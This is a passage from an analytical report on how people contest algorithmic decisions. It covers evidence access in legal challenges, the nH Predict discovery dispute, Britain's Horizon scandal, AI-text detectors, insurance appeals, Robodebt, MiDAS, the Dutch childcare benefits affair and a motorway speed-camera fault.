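Stewart examined 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material role in a decision against somebody. The cases cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart coded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the algorithm's logic or enough comparable cases to argue about how it behaved. Partial access meant the outputs alone, or a pattern inferred from aggregate data. Success meant a judgment or injunction for the challengers, a formal regulatory finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

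| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare results across applicants and show that a tutoring company's hiring software filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, could not see how the risk score used at his sentencing weighted its inputs, and he lost.

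Detailed explanations did not seem to make up for a lack of evidence. In four cases, the organisation had disclosed specifics such as weights or thresholds but the challengers had no access to evidence, and all four challenges failed. When challengers had access, they won 92–94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent.

The difference between 93% and 9% does not measure how much access would help people who now lack it, and Stewart does not claim that it does. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. All the cases reached a court, a regulator or another formal channel, so the study has no data on people who gave up earlier. The search also favoured successes, because Stewart selected consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000 from regulators' enforcement actions, and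 most of these count as successes by definition. Government agencies had access to evidence in every resolved case.

The group without access is also very small. One success in 11 cases gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 41%. With 17 more cases unresolved, the final success rate could be anywhere from 4% (1 of 28) to 64% (18 of 28). Another breakdown in Stewart's paper gives slightly different figures of 101 successes in 108 cases with access and 1 in 13 without.

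Stewart did all the coding alone and, when recoding 50 cases two weeks later, reached the same answer on access in 47. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. This rule is a problem because stronger cases tend to produce more specific claims, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was.

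All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that challengers need both evidence and a law under which it matters. The second requirement is sound, but these six cases are weak support for it. Courts dismissed suits such as *Force v. Facebook* and *Gonzalez v. Google* at the outset, before plaintiffs would normally receive a company's internal documents, so it is doubtful that anyone had full access to the algorithms. The Supreme Court also decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* on the scope of an anti-terrorism law, not on Section 230. If all six belong in the group without access, the success rates become 98% with access (101 of 103) and 6% without (1 of 17), but the study then has no cases in which challengers had full access and still lost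 because of immunity.

### A right to rerun the decision

Stewart proposes that people affected by a decision have a right to rerun the system with inputs they choose to change, which the paper calls "counterfactual interrogation". Some organisations already tell people what would have changed the result, such as an extra $5,000 of income, but the organisation chooses which change to mention.

Under Stewart's proposal, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test copy of the model version that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores and percentiles, but not the code or training data. In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

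Stewart suggests four results that would give grounds for appeal: a change that reverses the outcome, one that moves the person by more than 15 percentile points, one that moves a person close to the threshold by more than 5 points, and at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. None would overturn the decision automatically.

A rerun without the stranger's $500 debt could show the loan applicant that the error decided the outcome, but the applicant would still need to see the file and find proof that the debt belonged to somebody else. A rerun doesn't help when the relevant fact is not an input. For example, the owner of a run-down house in Cook County could not use one to test the effect of the house's condition, because condition is not an input.

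A person close to the threshold can nearly always find some change that reverses the result, so it is important to decide which changes should not matter. Stewart would have regulators define these for each field, but accepts that they will be disputed. For example, Maria's graduation year reveals her age, but it also gives some indication of her experience.

Organisations could cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, as in emissions-test fraud. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, mandatory logs and penalties to prevent this. Low use may be a bigger problem. Stewart expects demand to resemble that for credit report disputes, which number about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers, or 4%. To make the right easier to use, organisations would run a standard set of 10–15 tests on request and report the results in plain language, and publicly funded testers would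 help with difficult cases. Nobody has yet shown that this would correct more errors. A lender could find out by offering the tool to a random half of refused applicants and comparing how many well-founded appeals each group wins.

### What it took to get documents about nH Predict

Without such a right, people in the US usually have to sue a private company to see its internal evidence. One example is the lawsuit over nH Predict, the naviHealth model with the disputed "90% error rate". Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter.

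The surviving contract claims are based on UnitedHealth's statement in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that it used AI instead. UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of disclosure to cover only the named plaintiffs. The court refused, and the parties then argued over seven categories of documents. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted.

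| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth for post-acute care, and projected savings | General revenue and profit |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of staff who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
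| Oversight | Its AI review board's documents on the model, and relevant government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual cases | Names of staff involved in decisions about 300 patients | Names for the whole proposed class |

Some of the documents go back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth used the model. The court accepted that earlier practice was relevant, citing a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict.

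The plaintiffs still cannot rerun the model or check its estimate for Lokken against its rules and data. The court held that this material was not relevant to a contract claim, which depends on who made the decision rather than whether it was medically right. The disclosure may therefore show whether physicians actually made the decisions, but not how accurate the model was.

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply and soon asked for another month. Hilton (2026) reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company had by then reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages. In August the parties were still arguing over other records, including the company's bids to the government, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's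 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

Few patients could pay for discovery to contest one stay in a nursing facility, so it is worthwhile only in a class action. The results will not help other appellants much either. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the disclosed material will not be public. Discovery also burdens the company, which is an argument for giving each patient the relevant file when they appeal.

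### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Lokken plaintiffs are suing over money, but in the British Post Office scandal, people who could not examine a computer system went to prison. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real and prosecuted subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon.

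Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The rule dates from 2000. According to Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, it saves time because courts do not have to examine the reliability of every system. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission, the official law reform body, based the rule on simple devices such as breath-test machines.

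A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the forensic accounting skills to find faults in Horizon. They also needed access to the system to get evidence against it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

A group action by 555 claimants broke this circle. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that the system's original version was not "remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the case, leaving roughly £20,000 per claimant. The findings mattered more than the money because they opened the way to appeals against the convictions and to further compensation. Lord Beamish,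 a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, says the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence, which would be far more than it paid to settle.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence in a Ministry of Justice press release (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to remove the presumption in criminal cases and require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, they discussed a plan to change the courts' procedure rules instead. One speaker complained that this would leave the presumption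 in place, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

Removing the presumption would not have been enough to protect the subpostmasters. The ministry attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. New Law Journal notes that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading the court. The rule would, however, give the party relying on the system more responsibility for making sure it works. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how an accused person could make their case under any new process without proper access to the system, a question that applies whoever has the burden of proof.

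Fewer than 30 cases involve Capture, a faulty system that Post Office branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate those affected, but Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for a decision.

### Students accused by AI-text detectors

Students whose essays are flagged as AI-written are in a similar position on a smaller scale. Ordinary plagiarism software shows the passage a student appears to have copied, which both sides can compare with the essay. An AI detector gives a percentage and perhaps some highlighted sentences. These partly explain the flag, but without an original to compare, the student has no evidence to check.

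Students can offer drafts, notes or a document's edit history to show how they wrote an essay. But a student who wrote it in one sitting may have little to offer, so a missing draft doesn't prove cheating.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, which penalises writers with a smaller vocabulary. These results are for 2023 software and may not apply to current products.

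Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose students submit 100,000 essays, of which 5,000 are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 4,000 AI-written essays and 950 that students wrote themselves, so about 19% of the accused students are innocent. A university that takes the 1% to be the chance that an accused student is innocent will greatly underestimate that chance.

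Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating, and it stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. The dismissal rate doesn't measure how many students were innocent, because some guilty students may have escaped for lack of proof and some innocent ones may have been unable to produce notes or browsing records.

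Some students have gone to court. In early 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had accused of using AI, after finding that the university's decision had no valid basis. A ruling like this can correct a student's record, but few students can afford a lawsuit over an essay.

### When upheld denials go to an outside reviewer

Good evidence helps only if the reviewer is willing to act on it, and in health insurance the first reviewer is usually the insurer. KFF compared how often large insurers overturned their own prior authorization denials in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans.

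| Market | Overturned on appeal | If the insurer upholds the denial | Range among large insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | The case goes automatically to an independent reviewer | 40% to over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | No automatic outside medical review | 22% to 81% |
| ACA Marketplace | 43% | No automatic outside medical review | 16% to 54% |

The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted the results by each insurer's enrolment. It therefore does not mean that the Medicare Advantage rate fell from the 81% reported for 2024.

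The HHS Office of Inspector General has suggested that automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look more carefully at the first appeal, since someone else will check any denial they uphold. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a treatment costs $1,000, outside reviewers would overturn 60% of such denials, and each outside review costs the insurer $500. If every upheld denial is reviewed, upholding saves the insurer an average of $400 in treatment but costs $500 in review, so approving the treatment is cheaper. If only 5% of patients request an outside review, upholding saves an average of $970 and costs $25.

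For a $10,000 treatment, the insurer would save $4,000 by upholding the denial even with automatic review, so an insurer that cared only about money would still uphold it. Automatic review should therefore have the most effect on cheap treatments and on denials that an outsider would almost certainly overturn. It could also lead an insurer to approve cheap care that it was right to refuse, so a higher overturn rate does not prove that reviewers are deciding better.

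Centene's results give the explanation some support. It overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 54% in the Marketplace and no more than 48% in Medicaid. UnitedHealth is a counterexample, because it overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without automatic outside review. The wide range of overturn rates within each market also suggests that company policy matters at least as much as the review rules.

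The markets differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Patients in Medicare Advantage are mostly older and need different services, and their providers may more often leave out documents that they later supply on appeal. The denials that get appealed may also be more carefully chosen. KFF's figures aren't broken down by service or reason, so we can't use them to separate these explanations. A better test would be to automatically send a random selection of upheld Medicaid denials to outside review, tell insurers in advance which types of case were eligible, and see whether they overturned more of those.

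Automatic outside review does spare patients a second appeal, whatever its effect on insurers, but somebody still has to file the first one.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

UnitedHealth's defence in the Lokken case relies on human review. About 2,000 care coordinators at naviHealth can approve care but cannot deny it, and any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 physicians, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). This safeguard is much weaker if the physicians tend to accept what the software suggests rather than reach their own view.

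Experiments have found both behaviours. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, most students followed it, although their gauges showed that it was wrong.

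*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, acted more independently. A technical fault had caused a risk tool to show incorrect scores for some of the calls they screened. Staff were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

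Information and experience may explain the difference. The child-welfare staff did this work every day and had details from the call and the family's records, whereas the students were new to their task. But the students had accurate gauges, so having correct information is not always enough. Neither study tested appeals, where a reviewer has another reason to defer because overturning a decision means telling a colleague or employer that it was wrong.

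Employers can also make staff more likely to defer to a model by setting targets. Hilton writes that internal documents reportedly show naviHealth managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the number of days the model projected. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. If the target was for the average across many patients, staff could still have departed from individual projections, as long as stays that were longer and shorter than projected balanced out. The pay and evaluation records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose should help show how much freedom staff had.

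Knowing an earlier decision can sway even experts. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and told them it was a well-known false match by the FBI. Each examiner had actually judged that pair to be a match years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match. Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the design is strong because the prints were the same both times and only what the examiners were told about them had changed.

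In a two-step review, the reviewer first records a judgement based on the evidence alone, then sees the software's output and the original reasons, and explains any change of mind. This keeps the first decision from influencing the reviewer's initial judgement, but still lets them spot a misread document or an invalid rule in the original reasoning, which they could not do if it stayed hidden. The organisation can then count how often reviewers abandon their own view for the software's, and have somebody else check whether they were right to do so.

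## Correcting the errors that nobody appealed

When a reviewer finds that a false entry led to a wrong decision, the organisation normally corrects only that decision. The fault that produced the entry may have affected thousands of other people, who hear nothing about the ruling. Helping them requires systemic correction, which means finding the cause and repairing every case it affected, whether or not anyone appealed.

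A successful appeal often doesn't lead the organisation to correct the same error in other cases. Reviewers decide the case in front of them and may have no power to ask about others. Their ruling may be private or may not bind the next reviewer. The staff who handle appeals are rarely the people who maintain the software, so news of a fault may not reach anyone who can fix it. The organisation may also gain by waiting. If it collects money under a faulty rule, refunding the few people who appeal costs less than admitting the fault and refunding everyone.

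### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

All of this happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid social security benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, because their entitlement depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The government compared these reports with the tax office's records of their employment income, which covered longer periods. The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, explains that the system spread the tax office's figure evenly:

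assumed fortnightly income = employment income in the period / number of fortnights in the period

It then treated the difference between what the person had received and what this assumed income would have allowed as a debt.

Suppose that, under simplified rules, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 that fortnight. Someone has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. They then find a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stop claiming, and earn $26,000 by the end of the year. Their earnings average $1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

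| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would raise this false debt to about $6,078.

Averaging does no harm to people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and it can hide a real overpayment. Under the same rules, someone who earns $300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $75 of benefit, but averaging their income to $150 a fortnight produces no reduction, so people in that position had no reason to complain.

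Before Robodebt, staff manually reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked employers for information, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal that heard these cases. Under Robodebt, the department sent an automatic letter and left the recipient to disprove the figure. If the recipient did not reply, or the reply did not satisfy the department, it raised the debt. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, and many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements that old.

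The government claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the law required the department to use their actual fortnightly income, so debts based only on averages had no valid basis. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

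### Why 431 tribunal rulings did not stop it

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review their debt at a free, private hearing. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the use of averaging in 431 of these first-tier decisions and accepted it in about 114. Together, these are roughly one decision for every 800 people with an averaged debt. This figure leaves out people who asked only the department to reconsider and tribunal cases that ended without a decision about averaging, so it isn't an appeal rate, but it shows how rarely anyone outside the department tested the method.

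The tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of these 545 decisions. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that relied only on averaging, so the legal error rate for such debts was 100%. The overturn rate probably underestimated the error rate because some tribunal members accepted an invalid method, though a few of the other 114 cases may have included other evidence that justified the debt.

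In March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that the department's method was unlawful because an average could not prove that someone had been overpaid. Before ruling, Carney had sent the department questions about the law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the decision, but the department kept using averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although it had a duty to do so.

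If the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, the decision would usually have become public. An internal recommendation in May 2018 advised against challenging another ruling because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission found that not appealing had shielded the government from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Not appealing was also cheap. The average debt was about $4,070, so losing 431 cases would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the government was claiming. Galanter counted avoiding damaging precedents in this way among the advantages of repeat players.

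The department justified continuing the scheme by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging, so the appellants who lost unknowingly helped to keep it going.

Most of the 431 rulings probably never reached anyone who could have ended robodebt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Ms Bundy, the manager of the appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, so volume alone does not explain the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing rulings, following the legal principles in them and telling senior officials about the important ones.

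### What ended Robodebt and who got money back

Murphy counted about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years. It ended only after recipients challenged averaging in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019 the government conceded in a test case, *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, that an averaged debt was invalid. Other recipients had started a class action eight days earlier.

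That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and in 2020 it decided to reduce all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging to zero. By the time of the first class action settlement in late 2020, it had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million it had collected, or 94%. People did not have to appeal to get a refund.

The remaining dispute was mainly about interest and distress. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs. Eligible people did not have to prove a loss, and the government calculated each share from the size of the invalid debt and how long it had held the money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing. The department had largely worked out their debts from payslips and other records they supplied, so Murphy thought they would probably have lost at trial.

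The Royal Commission, which ended in July 2023, then increased the value of the case by making public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These supported a new allegation that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two members of the class action tried to appeal against the old settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, made up of $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

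About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 with averaged debts. Unlike the refunds, this compensation requires people to come forward, which is the same barrier that keeps many people from appealing.

After $35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, about $3,500 remains per registered person. Most registered people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which requires evidence but can lead to a much larger payment. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

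Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Under the new law, the new tribunal's president must publish rulings with significant legal or policy implications and tell ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel can give guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that a department could still avoid a panel decision by offering to settle.

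Publishing a ruling makes it harder for an agency to ignore quietly, but a later dispute suggests that it does not force the agency to follow it. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on a different method of dividing income between fortnights. Two months later the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. The disagreement was public this time, and it reached the Full Federal Court, which gave judgment in July 2025.

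### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which accused benefit claimants of fraud. The system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and examined claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology.

Averaging was again part of the problem. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread over the whole quarter, the wages come to about $462 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. The agency later reviewed fraud findings in which staff had played some part and traced 72% of its reversals to this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

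The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the agency's review of 22,427 cases. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The 93% describes only cases the computer decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017), though people sometimes apply it to all 53,633 fraud findings from the period. Staff had been involved in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%.

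If the rest of the second group was similar, about two-thirds of all the reviewed findings were wrong. The second group's lower error rate may mean that staff caught some of the computer's mistakes, but they may also have handled different kinds of case. Either way, having a person involved was not much of a safeguard, because almost half of that group's findings were still wrong.

The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given many of the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Even people who received the letters may have found them hard to follow. Steve Gray, who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that one person could get five or six notices about eligibility and then a separate accusation of fraud for each.

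Those who did appeal usually won. The auditor found that reviewers upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. The other 92% is not an error rate, although Open Minds calls it one, but it is close to the 93% from the review. If the appeals concerned fully automated findings, k in the earlier formula was about 0.8, so people with wrong findings were no more likely to appeal than others. Poor notice could explain this if it stopped people from appealing regardless of the strength of their case. If the appeals covered both groups of findings, k was above 5.

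The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it reviewed its earlier findings after pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, who requested an inquiry and then called for a review of every case. By August 2017 the agency had finished and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review could help people who had missed the appeal deadline, because the agency itself chose which cases to reopen.

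A federal lawsuit ended in February 2017, about 18 months after the automated findings had stopped, with a settlement that included the agency's reforms. A state class action, which the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed in 2015, moved slowly but revealed more about the scale of the problem. At a hearing, the state's lawyer disclosed that the agency had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims up to six years older than the system, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

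### Eight years of lost appeals in the Netherlands

Appeals against Robodebt and MiDAS tended to succeed, but in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the courts accepted the rule that caused the harm.

Dutch parents who receive a childcare allowance have to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. From 2011 to October 2019, the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, followed an "all-or-nothing" approach, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. A parent who could prove only some of the costs could lose the whole allowance.

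Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers €10,000 of it, but the parent can prove payments of only €11,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay €10,000. If the allowance fell in proportion to the unproven costs, the repayment would be about €417.

One family's case shows how the rule could trap people. The tax authority suddenly stopped their allowance in 2014, so they could not pay for childcare from September to December. It then demanded money back because they had not paid all their costs. Nextens reported that the family won at the Council of State. In 2017, the national ombudsman had already called for a remedy for affected families. After this ruling, the ombudsman had to ask the government again to help all 235 families in the group.

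On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in two rulings. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that these rulings reversed the existing case law. The court had changed its interpretation of the law, so it could in principle have done so years earlier, as it concluded itself in 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry prompted it to review its role. In the Raad van State's *Verslag werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming*, a working group at the court called it regrettable that the judges had followed the tax authority's approach for so long.

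During those eight years, a low overturn rate would have made the system look accurate, and each failed appeal added to the case law that the next parent had to overcome.

The new rulings affected hundreds of cases that were still before the courts, but their effect on parents who had already lost or had never appealed was less clear. The day after the court published them, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, a government advisory committee, wrote in its *interim rapportage* (2019) that they seemed to have far-reaching implications for reopening final decisions. The government then accepted the committee's proposal to compensate parents caught up in one fraud investigation, known as CAF 11. Correcting the rule for future cases and remedying past ones therefore took separate decisions.

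### A speed-camera fault on English motorways

Organisations sometimes find most of the errors themselves. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, disclosed in December 2025 that a slight delay between some of its variable speed cameras and the signs meant that a camera could record a driver as speeding after the limit had changed. Toth (2025), in *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined*, attributes the fault to a software update.

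National Highways identified about 2,650 wrong camera activations since 2021 among more than 6 million, or about 1 in 2,300 (*Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, 2025). Fewer drivers received a penalty, because the police do not act on every activation.

However, the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the fault on the M5 motorway, which prompted the search, came to light after a driver challenged a speeding offence. Lightwood said in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that the company informed the government on 10 September 2025 and then checked other sites. By 13 October it knew the problem was national, and on 17 October it told its supplier to stop sending the cameras' data to the police.

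The government promised to refund wrongly fined drivers, remove points from their licences and correct wrongful prosecutions. The police are to contact the drivers, who do not need to appeal. National Highways is also checking records back to 2019, when it began upgrading the cameras.

Police forces went further and cancelled cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* reports more than 36,000 dropped cases, at least 13 for every wrong activation. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding. Cancelling every case is quick and spares innocent people a wait, but it also lets off people who were correctly caught. Australia made a similar choice when it cancelled averaged debts without working out who had been overpaid.

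A random audit would probably have missed this fault. A sample of 385 activations, enough to estimate an error rate to within 5 percentage points, would have had about a 16% chance of including at least one wrong activation. For a 95% chance, auditors would have had to compare about 6,800 activations with the record of when the sign changed. Having a computer compare the two records for every activation would be more practical, and National Highways has now developed a data check to prevent further wrongful prosecutions.

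### How far and how fast each route reaches

These cases allow a rough comparison of the ways to correct a widespread error. The times below are measured from when the fault or scheme began.

| Route | Example | Errors corrected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | Robodebt tribunal rulings | 431 rulings for 433,000 people, or about 0.1% | 1–7 years |
| Test case | *Amato*, on Robodebt | One debt directly, then an end to debts based solely on averages | Over 4 years |
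| Ombudsman | Dutch report of 2017 | None immediately | About 6 years |
| Repair of all affected cases | Robodebt refunds | 94% of the money collected | Over 5 years |
| Repair of all affected cases | MiDAS review | All findings that reviewers judged wrong, with refunds under way | Nearly 4 years |
| Repair of all affected cases | Speed cameras | About 2,650 activations identified, with refunds promised | Over 4 years |
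| Class action | Second Robodebt settlement | Compensation for up to 125,000 of 433,000 people, or 29% | 11–13 years |

Correcting every affected case reaches by far the most people. It took four or five years in these examples, mainly because the organisations started late. Once the Australian government conceded the test case, it refunded most of the money within about a year. National Highways took about three months from reporting the first fault to publishing a national count.

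Such repairs are easiest when a computer can identify the affected cases. The Australian government could search for debts based on averages, and National Highways for activations soon after a sign changed. Michigan's staff had to reconsider tens of thousands of fraud findings, which took much longer. An organisation that has no record of which version of a rule or model produced each decision may have to reopen every decision.

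The routes also depend on one another, so the table cannot show what each would have achieved alone. The Robodebt refunds followed a test case and began while a class action was under way. The class action recovered compensation that the refunds did not include, and the much larger second settlement depended on evidence from a public inquiry.

Ombudsmen and auditors can look at many cases without waiting for appeals, but they usually cannot order a remedy, and they can also fail. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission strongly criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office for its part in Robodebt. The commission also recommended that the law require departments to help the ombudsman's investigations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

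### Whether individual appeals start wider corrections

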